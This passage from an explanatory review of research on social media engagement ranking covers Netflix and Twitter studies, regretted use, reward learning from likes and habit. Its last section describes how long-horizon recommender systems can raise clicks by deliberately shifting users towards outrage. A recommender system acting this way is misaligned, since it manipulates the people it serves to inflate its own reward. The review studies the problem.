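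They fitted the full model to three days of data on Twitter's automatically chosen notifications, covering millions of users, but did not test it on the main feed. When a user replied, the estimated probability that they valued the content was 93%, compared with 95% for a like and 96% for a retweet. The model also captured combinations of behaviours that a simple weighted sum would miss. For example, spending a long time in the app indicated value with a probability of 91% if the person had opened the notification from their phone's home screen, but 64% if they had clicked on it when already inside the app.

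These percentages depend on several assumptions. Milli and colleagues estimated how people behave with items they don't value by comparing notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that none of the random notifications had value and that half of the chosen ones did. They warn that if the algorithm had been trained to win clicks, its notifications might get more clicks without being more valuable. They judged the results by whether the behaviours came out in a sensible order, and did not check them against users' own ratings.

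The anchor can also fail to correct for temptation, because it depends on people using it when they are reflecting on what they want. Lingering on a tweet for more than 20 seconds came out as 99% likely to indicate value, but someone who is scrolling for longer than they meant to will linger too, and may not stop to press a button.

### What retention tests and the Netflix studies show

The best evidence in favour of engagement ranking is that it brings people back more often, as the platform tests described earlier found. Cunningham infers that engaging posts also tend to make people return. Under the two-selves model, people would visit less often if engagement ranking mainly lengthened the overrun, so the tests suggest that the average user gets something worth having from the ranking. However, the tests compare engagement ranking with a chronological feed, not with the best feed a platform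 could build. Platforms also gained retention by demoting clickbait, which shows that ranking by engagement alone does not maximise retention, the companies' own measure.

Two studies by Netflix staff and a university economist measure how much personalisation adds on a subscription service. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to the viewing of about 2 million American subscribers over 35 days in early 2025, then simulated other ways of choosing recommendations. They define engagement as the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. In the simulations, it fell by 4% with a standard method of the kind Netflix used ten years earlier, by 12% if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16% with random recommendations. Netflix did not switch subscribers to these systems, but the model's predictions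 of how viewers move between titles matched a separate randomised experiment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86.

Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people watch what Netflix recommends to them. They compared the chance that a targeted viewer watches a recommended title with the chance that an average viewer watches it unprompted. Only 7% of the difference came from the general effect of putting a title on someone's screen. Another 51% came from the system picking viewers who were already more likely to watch the title, and 42% from those viewers responding more strongly to seeing it. This is evidence against the idea that people watch whatever is put in front of them.

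The other study, *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), is a real experiment on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days, Netflix froze the recommendation system for some of them and gave the others every improvement it made. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. These gains are small, but they came from only two months of routine engineering on a mature system.

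Neither study measures whether subscribers were better off. Zielnicki and colleagues write that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, but they "refrain from making precise claims" about welfare because the effect depends on why subscribers watch more. They also note that subscribers pay nothing extra for each title, so researchers cannot use prices to infer how much subscribers value it.

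Aridor and colleagues looked at how well titles suited the people who played them. Subscribers with the improved recommendation system gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, or to the end if the title was shorter. But the titles they played were, on average, no better matched to them, and on some measures slightly worse. Better recommendations may have led people to watch extra titles that suited them less. It's unclear from the data whether the titles people switched to were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

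Their explanation for the extra viewing also relies on revealed preference. In their model, recommending a title adds a fixed bonus to its appeal, which they interpret as the search effort the viewer is spared. If part of that bonus were temptation, someone could play a title that was worse for them than switching off the television, and the experiment would still record a gain in engagement.

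## Do users value what engagement ranking shows them?

The Netflix studies recorded what subscribers watched, but not whether they thought it was worth watching. Researchers have asked users of Twitter, now X, that kind of question. In 2023, users liked the tweets that engagement ranking picked about as much as the newest tweets from accounts they followed, but they liked its political picks less. Other experiments, with money at stake, suggest that many people spend more time on social media than they want to, and that some would pay to have a platform disappear for everyone.

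### A side-by-side test on Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's ranking without the company's help. A browser extension, installed by 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023, copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. It covered the page while it worked, so users did not see the tweets in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a chronological baseline. On average, two or three of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds.

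Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. They judged which emotions each tweet's author expressed and reported their own. If they considered a tweet political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it attacked the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. The results cover 1,730 completed surveys, including some from people who took part more than once.

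The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one. The differences are in standard deviations, which here measure how much chronological feeds vary from user to user.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 | no clear difference |
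| Wish to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Among political tweets, 46% of the ranked ones expressed such hostility, compared with 38% of the chronological ones. Readers said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. They also reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to leave people happier and less angry, since contented users should be more likely to return.

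The two feeds differed little in how much users wanted to see their tweets. In the supplement to a preprint of the paper, Milli and colleagues give the average answers, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Across all tweets, the average was 0.51 for the chronological feed and 0.53 for the ranked feed. For political tweets, it was 0.52 for the chronological feed and 0.47 for the ranked feed. All four averages are about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", and the gap between the feeds on political tweets is equivalent to about five in every hundred answers changing from "yes" to "indifferent".

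A drop of that size is a poor result for a system that uses each person's history to predict what they will respond to, though it hardly shows that people hate their feeds. On politics, the ranked feed satisfied users less than sorting by time, which uses no information about them except whom they follow. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

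The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). Their judgements of the tweets' content may reflect their own politics, although the language model GPT-4 gave similar results when the researchers asked it the same questions.

The ranking also has some influence on the chronological feed used as the baseline. People tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and users may learn to write the kind of tweet it rewards. The comparison could therefore understate the ranking's long-run influence.

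### A feed built from users' own answers

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by selecting, from the roughly twenty tweets in each person's survey, the ten that person most wanted to see. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less hostility between political sides.

Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A Democrat's feed would have had fewer insults aimed at Democrats and about as many aimed at Republicans. It would also have had fewer tweets from Republicans. Twitter's ranking, by contrast, had raised the other side's share of political tweets from 11% to 16%. So if a good feed exposes people to opposing views, following users' wishes made the feed worse in this respect.

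This result depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. Participants had only three possible answers, so many tweets received the same score, and the researchers chose among them at random. If someone said "yes" to fourteen tweets, for example, the researchers randomly picked ten to fill the feed. When they instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply and the feed did not become more one-sided.

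The pool of tweets was also small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of it. Users might welcome civil tweets from the other side, but the pool may have contained few of them. A platform has far more tweets to choose from.

### Comparing feeds with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of about particular posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active X users in the United States, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants described their values in a survey based on a standard list of 19, including tradition, caring and hedonism. A browser extension collected their For You and Following feeds, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

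The researchers then measured which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed, counting only posts from accounts each person followed. X's ranking favoured posts that expressed conformity to rules, the security of society, or tradition, and disfavoured posts about caring for others, being dependable, or protecting nature.

The researchers used rank correlations to compare these patterns with people's own values. A correlation of 1 means two lists put the values in the same order, −1 means the order is reversed, and 0 means the lists are unrelated.

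| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that X's ranking favours | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, and they like and repost accordingly, but they also reply to posts in order to argue. Someone who cares about protecting nature might like ten posts about forests and reply only to one that calls conservation a scam. Twitter's 2023 weights counted a predicted reply 27 times as much as a predicted like, so that one reply could influence the person's feed more than all ten likes. The system would then show them more posts to argue with, and their replies would reinforce the pattern.

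Epstein and colleagues did not test this feedback loop experimentally, but they recommend doing so. They also had little data on replies. They could label the value of 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. If that share applies to the labelled actions, the last row of the table is based on about 65 replies.

The difference between the parties is better supported. In the team's preregistered replication, the correlation between users' values and the ranking was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. The ranking was therefore less aligned with Democrats' values in both studies, but it is unclear whether it is misaligned with Republicans' values at all.

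Epstein suggested two possible reasons to 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). X may have more right-wing content for Democrats to object to, or Democrats may be more inclined to reply to posts they disagree with. The study also found that the posts with the most engagement across the platform were closer to Republicans' values, which fits the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

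X did not respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied to the study in a post on X. Bier agreed that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke people into responding, but said that X had since fixed the problem. He said X gave the reply prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. X's August 2026 code adds 15 to the reply weight when two people follow each other, so Bier may have meant an addition instead of a multiplication. Either way, the change raises friends' posts above provocative ones without lowering the provocative posts' own scores. Epstein's data are from 2024, so they cannot be used to judge how well the change worked.

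### How much use do people regret?

Someone can like every video they watch and still wish they had stopped an hour earlier. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) measured this kind of overuse in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on the participants' Android phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

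Allcott and colleagues let a random group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately. Setting limits was optional and unrewarded, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they always stopped when they meant to.

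In a separate random assignment, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less also weakened the habit. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

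Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems. The time limits saved 22 minutes, but the full effect is larger because using the apps less today also reduces the desire to use them tomorrow. Including this effect, they estimated that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. The estimate depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds to incentives. It is probably too low, because the model treats the time limits as a complete cure for self-control problems.

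Individuals vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief on the experiment, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% of participants said they did not want to change how long they spent on their phones.

In the brief, Allcott and colleagues also estimate that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform gives American users benefits worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be better off with it than without it. Those who took the payments reported slightly higher well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. The gain was about the same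 as Allcott and others had found when people deactivated Facebook for four weeks.

The experiment did not change anyone's feed, so we can't tell from it how much of the overuse comes from engagement ranking. Notifications, messages from friends and boredom could all contribute, and participants spent some of the time in web browsers. The sample was not representative of American adults, and the experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people were using their phones more. The surveys also guided participants through setting their limits, and Allcott and colleagues expect that a limit feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

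### Why users would pay for a platform to disappear

People might keep using an app they would rather do without because they lack self-control, or because everyone they know uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied the second reason in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with more than 1,000 American college students. The study covered TikTok in July 2023 and Instagram in August and September.

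The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks. The students knew that the researchers would later draw an offer at random and pay it only to those who had asked for that amount or less. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, because asking for too much could make them miss an offer they would have accepted, and asking for too little could leave them deactivating for less than they wanted.

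The researchers then asked students for their price if the other participants at their university were also offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or would need to receive, for all participants at their university to deactivate together. The average answers among current users were as follows.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student deactivates | needs $55 | needs $47 |
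| Others have offers to deactivate too | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| All participants deactivate | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The first and last rows are consistent because they compare the same situation with two different alternatives. If a campus without TikTok has a value of zero, the last row shows that using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24 to the average user. The first row shows that leaving alone is $55 worse than staying, so being the only one without TikTok is worth −$79. The user is better off staying than leaving alone, but would be better off still if everyone left. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and point out that it can catch even people with perfect self-control. A company that looked only at the first row would conclude that its users were glad to have the product.

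About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users placed a negative value on having the platform on campus. Fear of missing out was the most common reason that users who wanted a platform gone gave for still using it. It was the main reason for 76% of such Instagram users and 40% of such TikTok users, according to a policy brief on the study, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026). People who did not use the platforms were even more likely to want them gone.

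Bursztyn and colleagues also ran the experiment with map apps, to check whether students were expressing a general dislike of technology companies or phones. Students placed a clearly positive value on having map apps available to everyone, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

The dollar amounts warrant some caution. The joint deactivation would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and participants put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. However, those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform. The deactivation would also last only four weeks, and some participants may have wanted a month off with their friends and then their accounts back. Although 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on the app in the experiment, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Bursztyn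 and colleagues also acknowledge that college students are not typical users. And a trap of this kind does not require engagement ranking, since people could also fear missing out if their feeds were chronological.

### Can we trust what people say they want?

The Twitter results probably don't arise mainly from participants giving survey answers that made them look good, such as asking for calm political discussion rather than a fight. If they did, participants should also have rejected attacks on their opponents, but the feed built from their answers contained about as many of those attacks as Twitter's own ranking.

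The objection applies more strongly to the study of values on X. Most people might say they value caring because it sounds good, and a feed that disfavours posts about caring would then look misaligned even if users had little interest in such posts. Still, the survey answers matched the accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted, so they reflected more than a wish to sound virtuous. The objection applies less to the experiments on overuse and collective traps, because participants had money at stake.

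It is also hard to judge a feed by rating its posts separately. Someone might say "yes" to each of ten posts about the same election and still find the ten together tedious. Or they might not want more posts like an alarming flood warning but be glad to have seen it. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the young adults it studied considered the balance and diversity of a whole feed when describing what they wanted. They also distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up whole feeds according to their own values, and the resulting order of posts was unrelated to the order in their engagement feeds. The mismatch therefore does not seem to come only from asking about one post at a time, although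 a different order is not necessarily a better one.

Coming back to a feed does not prove that people value it, although defenders of engagement ranking can cite it in reply to what people say in surveys. Some students would pay to have TikTok disappear but keep using it, and some people buy a time limit and then use the app until it locks. In a seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found that moving people from a chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement. This is good evidence that the ranked feed gives people something they respond to.

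The platforms' experience also suggests that clicks and viewing time don't capture everything that brings people back. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven content-ranking platforms, who agreed that adding users' survey ratings of individual posts to a ranking can improve retention.

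## How do likes, replies and habit change what users do?

Critics say that feeds "train" people, a term from animal psychology for rewarding a behaviour to make it more frequent. Likes do seem to have this effect. Users of several platforms post again sooner when their recent posts have done well, and Twitter users expressed slightly more outrage after other people approved of their earlier outrage. But most of the measured effects are small, and nearly all the evidence is about people who post or share, not those who only scroll.

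### Reward, surprise and habit

Reinforcement is the process by which a reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely. In the standard account, a person, or a rat pressing a lever for food, has a running expectation of reward and corrects it after each outcome:

**new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × surprise**

The surprise is the reward received minus the reward expected. Suppose a woman expects 10 likes for a photograph and gets 30. The surprise is 20, so with a learning rate of 0.1 her expectation rises to 12. If her next photograph gets only 5 likes, the surprise is −7 and her expectation falls to 11.3. With a learning rate of 0.5, her expectation would have risen to 20 and then fallen to 12.5. Posting becomes more attractive to her as she expects more likes.

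Unpredictable rewards keep this process going. If every photograph got exactly 12 likes, her expectation would settle at 12 and the surprises would stop. Animals rewarded only some of the time also tend to keep trying for longer after the rewards end than animals rewarded every time. Critics therefore compare checking for likes to playing a slot machine.

A habit is an action someone has repeated so often in the same setting that the setting triggers it, whether or not it still brings a reward. For example, a man might share headlines whenever he sees a share button, even if nobody likes his posts. A fall in likes should make someone who is learning from rewards post less often, but not someone acting out of habit.

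### Do people post sooner when they get more likes?

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested the theory on more than a million posts by 4,168 people. About half used Instagram, and the rest used three forums on men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. In their model, posting quickly takes effort, but waiting means missing likes. The more likes a person has been getting, the more they lose by waiting, so the sooner they should post again.

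On Instagram, the gap between posts was about 18% (about eight hours) shorter when a person's recent rate of likes was high than when it was low. On the forums, it was 8% to 18% shorter. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the learning model explained the timing of posts better than a model with a steady posting rate. The other 30% showed no clear sign of learning from likes.

Likes and posts could rise together even if likes had no effect. Someone on holiday, for example, may take better photographs and also post more of them. Lindström and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes and received likes that supposedly came from other participants. Each post got 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. This suggests that likes do affect posting, but the effect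 was small given the threefold difference in the average number of likes. The experiment did not test the slot-machine comparison, because the number of likes was equally unpredictable in both halves.

In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) applied a similar model to 16,613 Instagram users. Adolescents' average learning rate was 44% higher than that of adults in their thirties. But individuals varied so much that, if the rates followed bell curves, a randomly chosen adolescent would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult only about 52% of the time. A higher learning rate also means that adolescents lose interest faster when likes don't come.

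The same team ran an experiment with 194 people, who first received many likes for their memes and then few. Adolescents' mood fell by about 6 points on a 100-point scale when the likes dropped, compared with about 3 points for adults. Everyone received many likes first, so boredom may explain some of the fall in mood. The two age groups did not differ in how the drop in likes affected their posting speed.

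The newest study finds that habit matters as well as reward. In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models using the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. They explored the data from some of the users before registering their analysis plan and repeating the tests on the other 1,558. Models that combined reward learning with habit did best, and they fitted the data better than Lindström's model. People tended to post sooner after getting more likes than expected, but they also tended to keep to their recent pace however many likes they got.

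Frequent posters showed more signs of habit, although posting frequency accounted for only about 1% of the variation in the main measure. Younger people and women responded slightly more to likes, while older people and men were slightly more habitual. The participants had volunteered their Twitter names on a website about happiness, so they may not be typical users.

### Does approval lead to more outrage?

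Likes could also change what people post. The best-known evidence comes from Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They trained software to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied the software to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the other half about an airline passenger whom staff had dragged off a plane.

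If the likes and shares for a person's outraged tweets doubled, the model predicted that the person would post 2% to 3% more of them on the next day they tweeted. The estimate is still a correlation, although it allows for people tweeting more of everything when they get more feedback, and it held up when the researchers accounted for events on particular days. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, possibly because they had done most of their learning before the study began.

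Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 120 people each, on a simulated version of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets to learn what their new network liked, then made 30 choices between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and people chose them more often as the trials went on. In the second, participants who got more likes for neutral tweets moved towards those instead, so likes can train people in either direction. Because the instructions told participants to collect as many likes as they could, the experiments show that people can learn what earns likes, but not how much they care about likes in ordinary life.

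The tweets people saw at the start had a strong effect by themselves. In the first experiment, participants who had scrolled through a feed with 75% outraged tweets chose outrage on their first turn by odds of nearly 5 to 1, while those who had seen only neutral tweets favoured the neutral option by 1.7 to 1. A ranking could therefore make people more outraged by making outrage look normal, even without changing anyone's likes. A real ranking probably has a much weaker effect, since engagement ranking in the 2023 Twitter audit raised the share of hostile political tweets by only eight percentage points.

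These studies measured what people wrote, not what they felt. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had just tweeted, then asked other people to judge the users' outrage from the tweets. Readers consistently thought the users were more outraged than the users said they were. Someone may therefore learn to write angrier tweets without becoming angrier, and readers may not be able to tell the difference.

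### Sharing out of habit

In *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023) asked 2,476 people in four studies which news headlines they would share on Facebook. The 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the shares of false headlines. Habitual sharers also distinguished less between true and false headlines, and were less selective about sharing headlines that went against their own politics.

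In the fourth study, the researchers tried to change these habits with rewards. They showed 601 people 80 headlines. One group earned points for sharing true headlines and not sharing false ones, a second earned points for doing the opposite, and a third earned none. The points counted towards entry into a $20 lottery. Everyone then saw 16 new headlines, with no rewards, and chose which to share as they normally would.

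| Rewarded earlier for | True headlines shared | False headlines shared |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 66% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 54% | 33% |

The accuracy rewards still affected people's choices after the rewards had stopped, and did not reduce sharing, which a platform would care about. But the improvement came entirely from people sharing more true headlines, and they shared as many false ones as people who had earned no points. It is unclear whether the rewards created a habit, because the new headlines came straight after the training and people may just have kept using a strategy they had learned minutes earlier.

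The evidence on habitual sharers is weaker. In *Report #12* (2025), Transparent Replications, a project that checks published psychology papers, examined the second study, in which people rated the accuracy of headlines before or after deciding what to share. It found numbers it could not reproduce, a survey question that asked about reading news instead of sharing it, and comparisons with "weak habit" participants whose scores would have been below the minimum possible. It considered the problems too serious for a replication to be useful.

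One problem is that the study did not screen out careless respondents, which could have produced the main pattern. Most people scored low on the habit questions, so someone who clicked at random would appear to have a strong habit. That person would also share true and false headlines about equally often. The first and third studies had the same weakness. The checkers found fewer problems with the reward experiment and thought its minor errors did not affect the overall pattern.

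Ceylan and colleagues rejected most of the criticisms. They replied that they had obtained the results many times, including in later work that screened out careless respondents, and that dropping the faulty question did not change the results. Their reward experiment is therefore better evidence than their estimate of how much misinformation habitual sharers spread.

### Other people, the interface and the ranking

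Rewards on a platform come from three sources. Other people decide whether to like a post or reply to it. The interface turns their reactions into counts and notifications, and its endless scroll always offers another item. The ranking determines how many people see the post. If 2% of viewers like a post, it gets 2 likes when the platform shows it to 100 people and 200 when it shows it to 10,000. The author sees only the number of likes and may take it as a judgement on the post.

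The experiments by Lindström and Brady come closest to isolating the effect of other people's reactions, because they varied the number of likes while keeping the interface the same. They left out friendship and reputation, since the likes came from strangers or from the researchers. Ceylan's reward experiment used points instead of social reactions. In data from real platforms, the effects of other people's reactions are hard to separate from those of the ranking. Brady and colleagues point out that a ranking can influence moral behaviour by controlling how much feedback each post gets. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that posting more often may bring more visibility and so more likes.

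Reward learning can happen without a ranked feed. The adolescents in da Silva Pinho's study were responding to likes on a chronological feed, since their Instagram data date from March 2015 or earlier and Instagram did not begin ranking its main feed until 2016.

None of these studies changed only the interface, for example by hiding like counts from some users. Ceylan and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to Facebook's layout disrupted habitual posting. Turner and colleagues suggest that changing the interface may affect habitual users more than changing their rewards would.

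*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that changed the ranking on a video platform. Users saw about 400 videos a day on average, and the experiment altered at most one recommendation in every 400. During the week of the campaign, total use rose by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15%, and some of the effects on engagement lasted several more weeks. The researchers concluded that the recommender system had adapted to the change. For comparison, they cite a 2016 Facebook study in which encouragement from peers raised posting by about 0.7%.

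That experiment measured how much people watched, not what they posted. To find out whether ranking changes what people post, a platform would have to show the posts of randomly chosen users to more people, then observe whether those users began to post differently. None of the studies above did this.

### How creators adapt

Creators who earn money from their audience have a stronger reason to respond to the ranking than casual users do. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, describes creators on platforms such as YouTube changing how they work to suit algorithms they can't see. Shim and Jhaver's *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) reports that some creators adjust what they make because they believe recommender systems favour provocative material. Creators also ask for comments in the hope of reaching more people. This makes sense on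 X, whose published ranking weights favour replies over likes.

Interviews in *The Pin of Shame* (2025) describe creators who pin an offensive comment to the top of the discussion to shame the person who wrote it. Many also hoped that the quarrel would get their content promoted. They may be wrong about how the ranking works, but if many creators start quarrels to reach more people, the recommender system has more quarrels to choose from, however it ranks them.

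When creators adapt to the ranking, they change what is available for everyone to see. Even people with chronological feeds get posts written with the ranking in mind, such as the negative posts the Polish party turned to after Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

Adapting to a ranking can also change how much creators make and how good it is. In the economic model in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a ranking that shows viewers anything from their favourite category, regardless of quality, gives creators little reason to make an effort. If the platform sets a minimum quality for what it shows, able creators do just enough to meet it and the others give up. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) concludes from another model that a ranking designed only to satisfy users can make creators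 less willing to produce, which eventually reduces engagement. So a platform that stopped rewarding outrage would still have to give creators a reason to make something else.

### People can leave the box

Users can delete the app, mute the people who provoke them, or follow others, whereas a laboratory rat can't leave its box or choose which lever the experimenter installs. Studies of posting histories miss many of the users who leave, because researchers need enough posts to analyse. Turner and colleagues required at least 80 posts per person within a year. Someone who posted five times, got no likes and gave up would not be in their data, even though reward learning predicts that response. These studies therefore describe committed posters better than users in general.

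People also plan what they post. A creator can read X's published weights, see that the system rewards replies, and start asking for them, rather than learning this by trial and error. Turner and colleagues left this kind of reasoning out of their model. Planning and habit may produce posts that look the same, but a creator can drop a plan as soon as the weights change, whereas a habit may persist.

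Negative feedback doesn't always have the effect learning theory predicts. Lindström and colleagues cite a study in which people whose posts received negative ratings went on to write worse posts. The brain science is also less settled than talk of "dopamine hits" implies. Lindström and colleagues measured behaviour and say their findings can't show what happens in the brain. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), a review of research on status and polarisation, describes the neural link between engagement with outrage and reward processing as hypothetical.

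### Is it addiction?

The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, does not formally recognise social media addiction, as *Investigating the Moderating Effect of Language Attitude* (2025) notes. Researchers who use the term usually borrow their criteria from other addictions. *Hooked and Distracted?* (2025) lists six: putting social media before other activities, using it to change one's mood, needing more of it over time, becoming irritable without it, letting it interfere with the rest of life, and relapsing after cutting down.

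Without an agreed diagnosis, estimates of how many people are addicted vary widely. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* (2026) cites about 24% of social media users, while *The impact of social media use on college students’ mental health* (2026) cites 8.64% among medical students in Punjab, India.

*A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* (2026) gave a standard questionnaire to 720 students in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh and classed the 18.3% who scored 24 or more as addicted. That share depends heavily on the cutoff, since the average score was 19.4, less than five points below it. The most popular platform was WhatsApp, which 92% of the students used and which people use mainly for messaging. A high score therefore doesn't show that a ranked feed is to blame.

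Some people lose control of their use, which harms their studies, work or relationships. According to *Connected but at Risk* (2025), a review of research on young people, this is more common among adolescents who have low self-esteem, are highly impulsive or struggle to manage their emotions. These traits may lead to heavy use, result from it, or both.

The studies of reward learning do not settle whether heavy use is addictive. Lindström and colleagues say so of their own data, and Turner and colleagues found no relationship between habitual posting and well-being. Even the economists' *Digital Addiction* experiment measured unwanted use and did not diagnose a disorder. Someone can spend half an hour a day more on Instagram than they would like without meeting any of the six criteria.

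## Can a recommender gain by changing what people want?

A recommender system can gain by changing what people want, though likes and habit can also change what people do without any gain to the ranking. If a company measures success over a long enough period, items that change what a user wants can score better than items the user already likes. Simulated recommender systems have learned to exploit this. The platforms' published tests don't show whether any deployed system has.

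### One click or twenty sessions

A system that maximises the next click ranks items by how likely the user is to click on them now. A system that maximises clicks over many sessions also factors in how each item affects later clicks. Either system may change the user, but only the second can raise its score by choosing items for the changes they cause.

Suppose a feed shows one item per session, either news or outrage. A calm user clicks on news 30% of the time and on outrage 20% of the time. Each outrage session has a 25% chance of making the user agitated for good, and an agitated user clicks on outrage 60% of the time. If the feed shows only outrage, the average number of clicks in session t is:

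**0.6 − 0.4 × 0.75^(t − 1)**

Adding up the sessions gives these totals.

| Sessions so far | Clicks on a news feed | Clicks on an outrage feed | Chance that outrage has agitated the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 58% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.31 | 68% |
| 20 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 99.7% |

A system that maximises the next click shows this user news every time, and the user stays calm. Outrage is behind for the first three sessions but ahead from the fourth, and after 20 sessions it has produced 73% more clicks. Nobody at the company has to intend this. The engineers asked for clicks, and their data may contain no sign of the user's mood except the clicks.

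Long-horizon systems often discount later rewards, counting them for less than immediate ones. Even then, outrage would earn the highest total reward here if the sessions went on indefinitely and each counted for more than about 57% as much as the one before.

The agitation is an induced preference shift, since the user would have stayed calm on the news feed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider a simple case in which such a change is certain and permanent. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the changed user yields a higher average reward than the unchanged one ever could.

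A longer horizon can also protect users. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. In the example, news would again be the better choice for the recommender if agitated users soon deleted the app.

### What the simulations found

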